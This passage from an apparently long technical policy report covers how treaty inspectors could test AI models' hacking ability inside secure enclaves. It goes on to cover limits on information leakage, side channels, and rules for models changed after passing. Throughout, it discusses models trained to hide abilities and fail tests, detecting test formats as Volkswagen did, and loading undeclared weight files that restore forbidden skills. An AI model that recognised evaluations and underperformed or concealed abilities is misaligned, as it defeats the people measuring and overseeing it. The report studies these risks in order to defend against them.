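Pour Demain tried part of this design in the GLM-5.1 trial mentioned earlier, which ran on eight H200 GPUs in Tinfoil's enclaves. It read the activations with vLLM-Lens, an open-source tool from the UK's AI Security Institute. The enclave slowed the model by 33.4% with the tool attached, compared with 6.7% in ordinary use. McCann-Sayles and Verma reported these figures in June 2026, citing a technical brief by Pour Demain. Both work for Tinfoil, which published the results and sells the service they describe.

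The slowdown comes from how the CPU directs the GPU. Generating one token takes hundreds of separate instructions. To save time, the software normally records the whole sequence once on the GPU, as what Nvidia calls a CUDA graph, then replays it with a single command for each token. vLLM-Lens attaches small pieces of code that copy out the activations as each layer runs, and a replayed recording skips that code. The tool therefore has to turn the recordings off, so the CPU sends every instruction individually. In an enclave each instruction takes longer to send, and that delay is repeated hundreds of times per token.

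McCann-Sayles and Verma separated the two effects by also running the model without recordings and without the tool. The timings in their breakdown appear to come from a different model, but the pattern is the same.

| Setup | Outside the enclave | Inside the enclave | Slowdown from the enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings on, no tool | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% |
| Recordings off, no tool | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% |
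| Recordings off, vLLM-Lens attached | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% |

Nearly all the extra slowdown comes from turning the recordings off, and the tool itself adds at most a few percentage points. Verma and Drean later found a similar effect on newer GPUs, where running without recordings added 25 to 35 percentage points to the enclave's slowdown.

The 33% figure understates how much time the examiners would need because it compares the instrumented model inside an enclave with the same model outside one, and the instrumented model is already slow. In the table, reading activations inside the enclave takes 4.4 times as long as running the model there normally. Examiners could limit the extra time by reading activations on only some of the tasks. Doing so for 10 of 100 equally long tasks would make the whole test about a third longer. McCann-Sayles and Verma also suggest changing vLLM-Lens so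 that it turns off the recordings only for the layers under study, but nobody has done this yet.

In Verma and Drean's wider measurements, the enclave added about 1% to the time per token with software adapted to confidential computing. With unadapted software, it added about 30% when the GPUs were busy and more than 100% when they were serving few requests at once. Examiners would therefore lose less time to the enclave by running all their hacking tasks in parallel than by running them one by one.

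The trial showed that the method runs at an acceptable speed on a very large model, but it did not test whether the readings would catch a model trained to fail. GLM models have openly available weights, so the enclave also had no secret to protect. *vLLM-Lens*, the developers' description of the tool, acknowledges that it reads and alters only the residual stream, the running total that each layer adds to and passes on. Expert-routing analysis and input gradients would need further tools.

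The choice of H200s also matters if the host is hostile. Verma and Drean explain that Nvidia's confidential mode on that generation isolates a group of GPUs from outsiders but does not encrypt the data passing between them. A host state with physical access to the server might be able to tap the links between GPUs and read the activations, bypassing the filter. Nvidia's newer Blackwell GPUs encrypt this traffic.

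### Secure testing and good testing

Scher and Thiergart consider secure testing mostly an engineering problem, but they think the science of good testing is immature, so many properties of AI systems might stay impossible to verify even with perfect security. They also doubt that existing chips could withstand attacks by a well-resourced state.

Recent work, such as the pilot by Trask and colleagues, supports optimism about the engineering when the parties want to cooperate. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is a better guide to how far testing between rivals has to go. It defines four levels of assurance, of which only the highest would let an auditor rule out significant deception by the company under audit. The best current practice reaches the first level. Brundage and colleagues recommend the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers, and judge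 that the third and fourth are not yet feasible, technically or organisationally. A treaty test between rivals needs the fourth level from the start, because the tested state may be lying.

The evidence that evaluation is immature is stronger. In *The Law of Evaluation*, Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) call current practices "strikingly thin" and criticise the reliance on fixed benchmarks, internal demonstrations and short tests. They are writing about how institutions use AI, so they are partly criticising organisations that don't apply existing methods. The deeper difficulty for treaty tests is that nobody knows a model's true ability independently of the tests. Engineers can check an enclave by attacking it, but examiners have no correct score to show them whether their result is too low.

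Planted models can be used to estimate how often examiners fail to bring out a hidden ability. A trusted laboratory would take models with a known ability, train some of them to hide it, and ask the examiners to recover it without telling them which models had been trained this way. If the examiners succeeded with 20 out of 20, their true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, with 95% confidence. About 60 successes in a row would lower that limit to below 5%. The laboratory might be less skilled at hiding abilities than a rival state, so these figures would apply only to the kinds of hiding it had tried. They would at least give the parties some basis for the assumption, used earlier to set the pass mark, that the examiners bring out 60% of a model's ability.

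The treaty could limit what a model can do after a specified effort to elicit its ability, including the prompts, tools, token budget and fine-tuning to be used. Inspectors can check compliance with such a rule, but they can't prove that no method would produce a higher score. The rule would still allow a model that exceeds the limit with slightly more effort than the treaty specifies. The parties would therefore have to review the specified methods as elicitation improves, much as they would have to lower a cap on training compute as algorithms improve.

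## What the test discloses and to whom

Wider access gives the examiners a more reliable score, but it also shows them more of the tested state's secrets. The inspecting side could lose secrets too. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) describes this problem between companies and outside auditors, but its account closely fits rival governments.

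### Secrets on both sides

Bucknall and colleagues define the problem with sets. Let P_M be the information that the model's owner wants to keep private, and R_E the information that the evaluator needs. There is a privacy problem if the two sets overlap, written P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅. The owner may also need information (R_M) that the evaluator wants to keep private (P_E). If both pairs overlap, the problem is mutual. Their lists, adapted to a treaty test, look like this:

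| Whose secret | What it is | Why the other side wants it |
|---|---|---|
| Tested state | Weights and activations | Tests that look inside a model can find more than tests that only read its answers |
| Tested state | Architecture and size | They help examiners explain a surprising result |
| Tested state | The code that runs the model and chooses its answers | The same weights can score differently under different code |
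| Tested state | Safeguards, and any version of the model without them | Examiners need to measure ability without refusals |
| Inspecting side | Questions and answer keys | The tested state wants to know that the tasks are fair |
| Inspecting side | Scoring code and methods | The tested state wants to check the grading, and that the examiners do nothing else |
| Inspecting side | Knowledge of weapons and attacks behind the questions | It is useful to a rival in its own right |

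The tested state needs assurance that the examiners are staying within agreed bounds. The obvious way to get it is to watch them work, but that reveals the questions, which the state doesn't strictly need to read.

Companies mostly protect the model at the expense of the test's secrecy. Outside evaluators usually send their questions to the developer's own servers, where the developer could record them. Some developers offer not to keep the data, but Bucknall and colleagues doubt that evaluators can verify this. The makers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning test, therefore tested OpenAI's o3 model on a "semi-private" set of questions and held back the fully private one. Bucknall and colleagues add that a badly written law could instead favour the test's secrecy and put the model's security at risk.

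The Volkswagen emissions scandal is a close parallel to cheating on a capability cap, because the company also wanted a low reading. Its software used the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the air pressure and the length of the drive to recognise the official test, and ran the emission controls fully only during the test. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency, those inputs precisely tracked the test procedure's parameters. A state that knew the format of a hacking test in similar detail could train its model to recognise the format and fail. The examiners therefore have reason to hide their methods as well as their questions, and to vary both.

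### Why rivals can't simply share the questions

Leaking a test of dangerous capabilities makes it less useful as a test and may also help someone cause the harm it was designed to prevent. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, gives the example of testing a model's insight into biological weapons, which may itself require knowledge of those weapons. The answer key is the most sensitive part because it shows which approaches work and which fail.

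Hacking questions have the same problem. If one of the 100 tasks depends on a flaw in real software that the vendor hasn't fixed, the tested state could use the flaw in its own attacks, or fix it in its own systems and shut out the inspecting side's intelligence service, which was using it. A task that uses a copy of a defended network shows how the inspecting side defends its networks. The tested state can learn from the choice of subjects alone which attacks the inspecting side fears and which it thinks an AI could carry out.

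The inspecting side could reduce the damage from a leak by inventing everything in the test, using made-up networks with planted flaws. A leak would spoil the test but reveal little else. Invented tasks may be easier or harder than real ones, though, so the score would be a weaker measure of what the model could do to a real target. Invented tests also work better for hacking than for biology, where a realistic question has to be about real organisms.

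### A leakage budget

The parties can limit how much information the test discloses by agreeing on a leakage budget, measured in bits. One bit can answer one yes-or-no question. A message chosen from N possibilities carries at most log₂ N bits, so a whole-number score from 0 to 100, which has 101 possible values, carries at most about 6.7 bits.

| What leaves the test | Calculation | Maximum size |
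|---|---|---|
| A pass or fail verdict | log₂ 2 | 1 bit |
| A score out of 100 | log₂ 101 | 6.7 bits |
| A pass or fail for each of 100 tasks | 100 × 1 bit | 100 bits |
| A million tokens of the model's output | 1 million × 2 bytes | 2 MB |
| Output from 100 tasks of a million tokens each | 100 × 2 MB | 200 MB |
| Activations from one layer for a million tokens | 1 million × 6,000 numbers × 2 bytes | 12 GB |
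| The weights of a trillion-weight model | 1 trillion × 1 byte | 1 TB |

Two bytes per token is enough for a vocabulary of about 65,000 tokens. Some models have a larger vocabulary, which adds a bit or two per token.

These maximums hold however skilled the spy is. Even if someone had tampered with the test software so that it hid pieces of the weights in the model's answers, copying out the whole terabyte at 200 MB per test would take 5,000 full tests. Releasing activations protects the weights much less. Recording one layer 84 times would produce about as much data as the weights contain, as would recording every layer of an 80-layer model once (960 GB). The glass-box design therefore needs a filter on what leaves the test, while a test that releases only a verdict can use a much simpler one.

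*Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) calculates how much information the AI auditor mentioned earlier, which runs inside an enclave, can disclose. The auditor can give only four answers, so each reveals at most 2 bits. A session of about 40 questions therefore reveals at most about 80 bits, whatever the questioner is trying to learn.

The cap on questions is needed because small answers add up. Someone could recover a secret 256-bit encryption key in 256 questions by asking whether the first bit is 1, then the second, and so on. Rowstron concludes that the budget makes recovering the key infeasible, which is true for one session, since 80 bits leave 176 unknown. But at 40 questions a session, the seventh session would complete the key. A treaty that allowed regular tests would therefore need a single budget for all of them.

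### Why counting bits doesn't measure value

A leakage budget limits how much information gets out but doesn't account for how useful it is. A gigabyte of routine program output may be worthless to a rival, while a few lines of a hacking transcript may describe an unknown flaw in widely used software.

Design ideas also take little data to convey. Bucknall and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. One of their examples is a faster way of calculating attention (the step in which a model relates each token to the others), with a claimed speed-up of 7.6 times. An engineer could explain the main idea of such a method in a page of text, about 3 kilobytes.

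Outputs can reveal the design without anyone describing it. At each step a language model gives a score to every token in its vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities. It calculates the scores by multiplying a short list of numbers, h, by a fixed table, U:

s = U h

The length of h is the model's width, one of the main facts about its architecture. Suppose the width is 6,000 and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. Each s is then a list of 100,000 scores, but every list is a mixture of the same 6,000 columns of U. An examiner who collected 7,000 lists would find with standard linear algebra that only 6,000 were linearly independent, and that number is the width. Bucknall and colleagues cite work that used this kind of access to extract the width of undisclosed models.

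The 7,000 lists would take up about 1.4 GB, but the width calculated from them, 6,000, takes only 13 bits, about as many as two scores out of 100. If the inspecting side's scoring code did the calculation inside the enclave, it could report the width disguised as two test scores. The budget wouldn't prevent this, so the tested state also has to check what the scoring code calculates, either by reading it or by restricting what hidden code may do, as Trask and colleagues propose.

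Evaluators have good reason to want the probabilities, because the model then has to answer each question fewer times before the average stabilizes. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that legal agreements could cover the risk of extraction. This may work between companies, but rival governments would do better to let the scoring code use the probabilities inside the enclave and release only the final result.

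A rival could also train its own model to imitate the transcripts. A hundred successful break-ins by a stronger model would be useful training examples and would take up less than 200 MB. The tested state should therefore resist releasing full transcripts, even though they can't contain its weights.

### What leaks beside the output

People near the machines can learn about a model without seeing any of its output. Encryption hides a file's contents but not its size, so a one-terabyte upload suggests a trillion weights at one byte each. The number of GPUs and the memory in use also suggest how many weights the model has.

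An observer can infer something about a model's design from its speed. To generate a token, a GPU has to read the weights it needs from its memory, and an H100 can read about 3.35 terabytes a second. Thirteen H100s, enough to hold a trillion one-byte weights, can read about 44 terabytes a second, so a model that used all those weights for every token could produce at most 44 tokens a second for one user. An observer who measured 200 would conclude that each token uses at most about a fifth of the weights, so the model probably sends tokens through only some of its sub-networks. This isn't certain, because some systems gain speed by having a smaller model draft several tokens at a time for the main model to check.

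Power use shows when the machines are busy, which matters even if the tested state hosts the test and already knows everything about its own model. Suppose each task ends when the model solves it, or after six hours if it doesn't. The host could watch the electricity meter, count the tasks that ended early and estimate the score. If the score looked too high, the host could switch off the machine before the enclave signed anything.

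Padding and fixed schedules deal with most of this, at a modest cost:

- **File size.** Each state adds random data to bring its upload to an agreed size, such as 4 TB. For a 1 TB model, that means 3 TB of extra data, which takes 40 minutes to send at 10 gigabits a second.
- **Number of machines.** Every test reserves enough GPUs for the largest permitted model. Reserving 50 H100s for 60 hours costs about $7,500 at the rental price of $2.50 an hour implied earlier, against $1,950 for the 13 that the model needs.
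- **Time and power.** Every task gets the full six hours, and the GPUs do meaningless calculations at full load whenever the model finishes early. With ten tasks running at once, 100 tasks take 60 hours.

Rowstron similarly suggests that the AI auditor could spend the same amount of time, such as 20 minutes, on every answer, though the prototype doesn't do this. At 20 minutes each, forty questions would take more than 13 hours.

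Cryptographic proofs also need padding. In *VeriRouter* (2026), a system for proving how a service routed a request to a model, the prover can choose among several standard proof sizes, and the choice reveals roughly how large the private workload was. Using one size for every proof hides this, but small workloads then take as much computation to prove as large ones. The system's guarantee covers only the proof, not what an observer learns from watching the machines.

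Side information goes mainly to whoever is close to the hardware, so the choice of host decides which secrets are exposed:

| Who | What the test tells them | What they may pick up as well |
|---|---|---|
| Tested state | The result, and the questions if it runs the test itself | The length of the questions and the time each task took, if it hosts |
| Inspecting side | The result, and transcripts if its staff grade them | The model's size and speed, if it operates the machines |
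| Other treaty members | The signed result | Whether a retest took place |
| A cloud company hosting the test | Nothing | File sizes, timing, power use and the number of machines |

In the system of Trask and colleagues, the parties decide when they submit their code whether one or both of them will receive the result.

### The score as intelligence

Even a test that leaks nothing else discloses its result. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) explains that the verifier of a zero-knowledge proof still learns whatever the claim itself reveals. A claim such as "this model solved 12 of our 100 hacking tasks" reveals a good deal.

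Suppose the inspecting side's best model solved 12 of the test tasks and the rival's model solves 3. Both scores are under the pass mark of 13, but the inspecting side now has good evidence that it is ahead in a militarily useful skill. If the rival's model solves 3 tasks the first year, 6 the second and 11 the third, the inspecting side can also estimate how fast the rival is improving and when it will reach the limit. If the test reported only a pass each year, the inspecting side would learn only that the model had stayed under the pass mark.

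The two states would probably disagree about whether to publish a precise score or only a verdict. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, an essay in War on the Rocks, discusses a treaty that gives early warning of a rival's progress. A state that expects to fall behind may welcome the warning, while a leader that expects a lasting advantage has little reason to take part. The same reasoning applies to a precise score, which also gives warning. A state far below the cap may also prefer a bare verdict, because its rival would learn from a low score how little it has to fear.

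A bare verdict is hard for the tested state to contest. A state told only "fail" can't know whether its model exceeded the limit, the grading program misread some answers or one task was broken. Other countries can't know either, which makes it harder for them to decide whether to support sanctions. The tested state could reasonably ask for more detail, but that detail would also help its rival.

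Rowstron's protocol has a partial solution. During the audit, the AI auditor writes a full log of what it read and why it reached each answer, then encrypts it so that only the audited party can open it. Both parties keep a copy, and the audited party can open the log in a dispute, for instance in court. A treaty would have to change this arrangement, because the log would contain the inspecting side's questions. The enclave could instead split the key between the two governments, so that they must open the log together, or give the key to an agreed panel.

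The parties would also need rules on when to open it. Cankaya argues that they should agree in advance on a procedure that discloses more in stages and reliably ends by attributing the problem to either technical error or malice. For a capability test, the stages could be the score, then totals for each kind of task, then transcripts of the disputed tasks, shown only to the panel. The disclosure grows from about 7 bits to several megabytes, so a state that did nothing wrong may have to reveal secrets to clear its name.

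So an imprecise test threatens secrecy as well as fairness. On the earlier figures, a compliant model with a true success rate of 15% would usually fail the 100-task test, exposing its owner to demands for more disclosure, but would almost never fail one with 1,000 tasks. The longer test protects the tested state's secrets better, although it uses up ten times as many of the inspecting side's tasks.

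### Whether more assurance exposes more

Daley argues that verification and secrecy work against each other. His first example is the nuclear test ban talks of early 1963. Seismometers couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the ban needed on-site inspections. Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year, and Washington wanted seven. Inspections reassured each side but also gave the inspectors a chance to spy.

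No expert had calculated either number. In Daley's account, each was a political judgement about how much uncertainty a government could accept. If there were 40 unexplained tremors a year, one of them a secret test, and inspectors chose sites at random, three inspections would find the test 7.5% of the time and seven would find it 17.5% of the time, so the test would probably go undetected either way. The two governments also disagreed about procedures and wording, and the talks on a full ban failed. The treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests, which were the ones that needed intrusive inspection.

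*Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) points out that better monitoring technology doesn't always make agreements easier, because it can also make spying more effective. Daley adds that with AI the problem reinforces itself. Fear of spying leads a state to restrict what inspectors see, which leaves more doubt about compliance. Domestic opponents of the treaty use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of spying. Better AI analysis speeds this up because it can extract more from the same data. A series of harmless-looking reports on chip use might show how often a laboratory runs experiments, especially when combined with satellite images, hiring records and power consumption. A rival can also store the data and analyse them years later with better tools.

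Double-blind testing challenges this argument. Isaac and colleagues claim that it "eliminates" the old compromise, in which either the evaluator disclosed its questions or the developer disclosed its weights. OpenMined, which built the software, claims only that it improves the trade-offs between confidentiality and transparency.

For the test itself, the double-blind approach does weaken the link Daley describes. Each extra inspection in 1963 would have put foreign officials on another piece of Soviet territory. In an enclave, going from 100 questions to 1,000 makes the verdict much more reliable, but the inspecting side still receives one bit. Harack adds that human inspectors see and remember whatever is around them, whereas both sides can check a program down to the byte to confirm that it passes on only what it should.

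Verification again requires more disclosure when the inspecting side doubts the result for reasons that more test questions can't settle. If it suspects that the state trained the model to fail, it will ask for fine-tuning, activations or training records, each of which exposes more. If it suspects a second, undeclared model, it will ask about chips, power and staff, and Daley's argument about monitoring computing applies in full. The test also relies on the strong assumption that the enclave can withstand a government's attack.

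The evidence from pilots is limited too. Bucknall and colleagues note that the 2024 trial with Anthropic and the UK's institute required disclosing the model's architecture to the evaluators. In 2026, Trask and colleagues listed hiding the architecture as future work, and AVERI's staff read the model's replies. Neither pilot involved parties with a strong reason to analyse all the information the test released.

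The record of nuclear inspections is more reassuring. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), states feared that inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency would steal industrial secrets, and Japan pushed for especially strict confidentiality rules. By the agency's own account, there has been no substantiated case of such a disclosure since 1970, and no inspected government has complained of one, though spying could have gone undetected. This record suggests that states can live with some exposure for decades if the inspecting body handles information carefully.

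MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), takes the same approach and requires its agency to "take every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets". Daley proposes a standard that goes beyond such a promise, which he calls filterability. Under it, the inspected state can check what the monitoring system collected, kept and disclosed, and the technical body tests how much information leaks when someone asks repeated questions or combines the answers with other data. He doubts that anyone can yet show that monitoring of large data centres meets this standard against a hostile state.

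A capability test involves much less to check, and the parties could rehearse it with a model whose details are already public. They would give analysts all the information that left the test room, along with the timing and power readings, and ask them to work out the model's size, design and score. If the analysts did better than they could have from the verdict alone, the parties would know what to pad or remove before either side brought in a secret model.

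## When the model changes after passing

A signed result covers one file of weights run by one set of software, and states will keep changing both. A developer may fix a fault, compress the weights to save memory or train the model on new examples. After any of these, the hash no longer matches the commitment c, so a strict treaty would treat a model with one rounded weight as untested. A more dangerous problem is that a state can make its model more capable without changing the hash, by giving it better tools, more time or several copies to work with.

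### Which changes matter

Compression and fine-tuning both change a model's hash, but compression seldom adds ability, while fine-tuning can. In October 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that filtering, which means leaving dangerous data out of the training set, worked on open-weight protein models but would not necessarily survive fine-tuning. Someone with the weights might be able to train the missing ability back in.

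Developers may also keep training a model after outsiders have tested it. In November 2025, AISI published alignment tests of a pre-release snapshot of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Any later training would have changed the weights, so a treaty could not simply apply such a result to the released model. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR the final checkpoint, along with a "railfree" version. But METR accessed both through OpenAI's interface, which gives an evaluator no hash to check.

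Other changes leave the weights alone. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), GPT-5.5 Pro is the same underlying model as GPT-5.5 but uses more parallel computing for each answer. OpenAI usually applies GPT-5.5's safety results to both, but it tests Pro separately where the extra computing could materially affect the risk. AISI found in mid-2026 that raising an agent's computing limit changes its measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks it can solve.

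Better agent software can have a similar effect. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a forum post, argues that much of the practical progress between April and December 2025 came from Claude Code and Codex, programs that let a model work with a programmer's files and tools. The evidence is weak because new models came out in the same months, and the post can't separate their effect from that of the software.

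| Change | Does the declared file's hash change? | Can ability rise? |
|---|---|---|
| Compressing the weights | Yes | Seldom |
| Fine-tuning the weights | Yes | Yes |
| Adding a small separate file of extra weights | No | Yes |
| Longer reasoning, or several copies at once | No | Yes |
| New tools or agent software | No | Yes |

Brundage and colleagues recommend that every certificate name the conditions it rests on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how the company deploys the model. It should also define which changes are large enough to require another evaluation. They compare this to aviation, where an organisation that no longer meets the requirements after a change must apply for an amended approval. The AI field has not yet agreed on what should trigger a new evaluation, so a treaty would have to list its own triggers.

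### Retesting every version, or permitting some changes

The treaty should count near-identical versions as one model and add up their results. Testing every new hash separately would be simpler, but it would bring back unlimited retests, because a state could alter one weight in its last decimal place and try again. With fourteen such versions, a model at exactly the 20% limit would have a 49% chance of passing the 100-task test at least once. Adding up the results would turn those fourteen short tests into one test of 1,400 tasks.

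The parties could instead agree on a list of changes that don't need a retest, as long as the state makes them in an enclave that logs the old hash, the procedure and the new hash. The prepare stage of the Cambridge protocol does this for compression, and Schnabl and colleagues suggest it could also cover fine-tuning.

A pass should carry over only from a stronger version to a weaker one, so a compressed copy can inherit the full model's pass, but not vice versa.

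Fine-tuning is harder to put on the list because its effect depends on the training examples. The earlier proposal to limit what a model can do after a fixed amount of fine-tuning would help. If the state were permitted 100 GPU-hours and used 30, the log would show 70 remaining for all later versions together. The permitted amount should be well below the amount tested, because the state might choose better examples than the inspectors did.

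### Keeping a history that nobody can rewrite

These rules need a reliable record of how each version came from the one before. *Atlas* (2025) proposes such a record for AI development in general. Software on the developer's machines signs a description of each step, including its input and output files, and adds it to a public log. The log is a Merkle tree that only accepts new entries at the end.

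Under a treaty, inspectors would need to keep only the latest 256-bit hash at the top of the tree. If the state later deleted or altered an entry, the log would no longer be consistent with that hash. But this check would not detect a step that the state never recorded.

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a way to detect unrecorded training. The system records a signed entry for every training update, with fingerprints of the weights before and after the update and a hash of the training examples. To make a fingerprint, it multiplies each table of weights by a smaller fixed table of random numbers and hashes the product. It also repeats randomly chosen updates to check that the declared procedure gives the recorded result. If the state trained the model without recording the updates, the final weights would not match the fingerprint in the last entry.

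On a model with about 2 billion weights, the system increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. Liu and Sharma designed it for scientific publishing, where the verifier holds the final model. Their fast version also assumes the trainer cannot copy or alter a deliberately obscured program, which is unsafe to assume of an intelligence service. A treaty would need to put the verifier and the signing program in an enclave or a guarded room.

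Detection also depends on the share of updates that the system repeats. If it repeated 1% of them at random, it would have a 95% chance of catching a run with 300 false updates, but only a 5% chance of catching one with five. A few updates can be enough to bring back hidden abilities, as fine-tuning on a single correct example did in the sandbagging exercise. Training after a pass is usually short, so inspectors could repeat all of it.

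Cryptographic proofs of training would remove the need to trust the signing program, but they are far from ready. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) cites a system that takes under a second to prove one update to a network of 10 million weights. A trillion-weight model is 100,000 times larger, so at the same rate each update could take up to 28 hours. These proofs also reveal the training method, which is often a trade secret.

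ZkAudit, a system described in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, would let auditors ask questions about the training data after the developer has committed to it. Inspectors could ask whether any examples concerned hacking, and receive an answer and a proof without seeing the examples. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) proposes proofs that fine-tuning followed a declared data policy.

### Measuring how far the weights have moved

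Hashes can't distinguish a small repair from a new model. Shang, Yu and Chen (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Integrity*, address this with zero-knowledge proofs about the difference between two versions:

Δ = W* − W₀

The tested model is W₀ and the new one is W*. The verifier sees commitments to both models but not their weights. The state can prove one of three things about each block of weights.

- **The change is small overall.** The state adds up all the changes in the block, giving each a random plus or minus sign, and proves that the total is under a threshold. Large changes tend to give large totals, so it repeats this with different signs.
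- **The change follows a few patterns.** A rank-8 change to a block of 4,096 by 4,096 weights can be built from eight columns and eight rows, about 65,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. LoRA fine-tuning produces changes of this kind.
- **The change affects only a few weights.** The state proves that at most 100 have changed, for instance, without revealing which.

The prototype was tested on a fine-tuned copy of GPT-2, which has 124 million weights. The proof took about six minutes on one processor core and filled 1.7 megabytes, compared with 216 megabytes for the weight differences. At the same rate, a proof for a trillion-weight model would take about 35 days on one core, or under an hour on 1,000 cores. A full implementation would take longer, because the prototype only simulates part of the cryptography.

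In a separate experiment, the proofs of pattern and of number rejected all 500 false claims of each kind. The proof of overall size reportedly rejected 498 of 500 changes 1.5 times larger than allowed, but that figure is doubtful because a standard calculation using Shang and colleagues' threshold and 40 random totals gives a rejection rate of about 13%. The size proof needs an independent check before a treaty relies on it.

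Permitted changes can also accumulate. Ten updates of rank 8 can add up to a single update of rank 80, so the state should measure the distance from the last tested version, not from the previous version.

The bigger weakness is that a small change in the weights can cause a large change in ability. Shang and colleagues acknowledge that their method constrains how the weights change, not how the model behaves. A LoRA update can remove a model's refusals or bring out a hidden skill while staying well inside a rank limit. The proofs would help stop a state from passing off a newly trained model as an update, since a new model would differ from the original in nearly every weight and in no simple pattern. But a fine-tuned model should still be retested on the abilities that the treaty limits, even if it comes with a proof.

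### Writing tools and compute into the pass

To account for changes that leave the weights alone, the signed result has to cover more than their hash. It could list the agent software, tools, token budget per task, reasoning setting and number of copies that may work together. Using the model outside those conditions would then require a new test.

The number of copies can matter as much as the software. Running several copies against one target gives the same advantage as repeated attempts, because a user can recognise a successful break-in and discard the failures.

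An enclave can enforce a token budget for one session, but it can't easily stop a user from dividing a long task into many short sessions. Tools are also ordinary software, so anyone with access to the model's answers can write them. The parties would do better to test the model with far more help than they permit in use. If states may spend two million tokens on a task, the examiners could allow eight million. That margin keeps a modest improvement in tools from immediately pushing the model over the limit. AISI and the security company Irregular similarly found that evaluators need large token budgets to understand what recent models can do in cyber tasks.

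### When a pass should expire

No list of conditions will cover every new tool or prompting method, so a pass should also have an end date. A model far below the limit can go longer between tests than one just under it.

Suppose the limit is a time horizon of L hours and the model measures m. If the horizon doubled every T months, it would be m × 2^(t/T) after t months, and it would reach L when

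t = T × log₂(L / m).

If the limit is 16 hours and the measurement is 4 hours, the ratio of limit to measurement is 4, and its base-2 logarithm is 2. With a doubling time of 4 months, the pass lasts 8 months.

| Measured horizon | Doubling every 3 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 9 months | 12 months | 21 months |
| 4 hours | 6 months | 8 months | 14 months |
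| 8 hours | 3 months | 4 months | 7 months |
| 12 hours | 1.2 months | 1.7 months | 2.9 months |

Time horizon measurements are uncertain, so the parties should use the upper end of the confidence interval to decide how long a pass lasts. If a model's measured time horizon is 4 hours but the upper end is 10, its pass would last 2.7 months instead of 8.

For a cap on the success rate, the calculation uses the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure), because the rate itself can't keep doubling past 100%. In the logistic curve that METR fits, with b equal to 1, the odds of solving a given task grow in proportion to the horizon. Going from a 10% success rate to the 20% limit raises the odds from 1/9 to 1/4, a factor of 2.25. If the horizon doubles every 4 months, that takes 4.7 months.

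These doubling times describe progress across successive models, and the figures here only illustrate the rule. A fixed set of weights becomes more capable only as people find better ways to use or fine-tune it, which probably happens more slowly than new models improve. The parties could measure this slower rate by retesting old models every year with the latest tools. If an unchanged model's horizon rose by 50% a year, the pass in the example would last about 41 months. Until someone measures the actual rate, using the faster trend is more cautious.

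Special hardware could enforce the expiry date. Petrie and colleagues propose licences that a chip's guarantee processor checks before it runs certain work. They argue that an expiring licence is the only reliable remote off-switch, because a chip's owner can block a signal to stop but can't forge a renewal. Whoever issues the renewals could also shut down a rival's data centres by withholding them, so Petrie and colleagues suggest requiring signatures from several governments and letting unlicensed chips keep running a basic set of safe tasks.

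The inspecting side could abuse a pass's expiry date without any special hardware by delaying the retest until the pass runs out. The treaty should extend the pass if the state offers its model for retesting in time and the inspectors fail to test it.

### Testing while the model is still in training

A state could also test its model at intervals during training, which would give warning before a dangerous model is complete. Petrie and colleagues describe chips that would run an automated evaluation at set points and halt training if the model exceeded the threshold. For example, the chips could test the model after 10%, 20%, 40%, 80% and 100% of the planned computing, so that the total computing used would at most double from one test to the next.

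Early scores would understate what the finished model could do. Developers usually teach a model to use tools and follow instructions late in training, so a half-trained model may fail hacking tasks it could solve after a day of fine-tuning. The examiners would therefore have to fine-tune a copy at each stage, as they do for the final test. Until such chips exist, inspectors could test some of the checkpoints whose hashes the state has logged, but they would discover a violation only after it had happened.

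### Checking that the model in use is the one that passed

The state has to show that the model it uses is the version that passed. Scher and Thiergart propose running the same weights and code in an enclave during the test and afterwards. The inference stage of the Cambridge protocol would enforce this by checking the hash when the model is loaded. At two gigabytes a second, hashing a terabyte takes about eight minutes, and with a Merkle tree several processors can share the work.

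The check has to cover every file that affects the model's answers. LoRA's extra weights can be stored in a small separate file, so a state could load the declared weights, pass the hash check and then add an undeclared LoRA file that restores a forbidden skill. The enclave should refuse any weights whose hash isn't in the log.

Rerunning a random sample of recorded requests, as in Cankaya's monitoring design, would also expose such a file, because the file would alter many of the answers. These spot checks work with chips without an enclave, but they need network taps and detect cheating only after it has happened.

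Both methods fail if the state secretly runs a copy of the model. It already has the weights. A trillion-weight model stored at 8 bits per weight takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a memory card the size of a fingernail, and two servers with eight H100s each could run it. Inspectors don't check the hash or sample the traffic on undeclared machines, so the copy could use any tools and any amount of fine-tuning. The problem resembles that of undeclared models, except that the state doesn't need a secret training run.

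Two proposals would make it harder to copy the weights secretly. Scher and Thiergart suggest strong security to keep the weights from leaving a data centre, and close monitoring of everything that happens there. Petrie and colleagues propose chips that would log every transfer and encrypt the weights so that only named devices could read them. Both protections have to start during training, before the state has an unprotected copy. A state that already holds the weights of its current models could promise to delete the other copies, but it couldn't prove that it had.

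### Testing every release or only a sample

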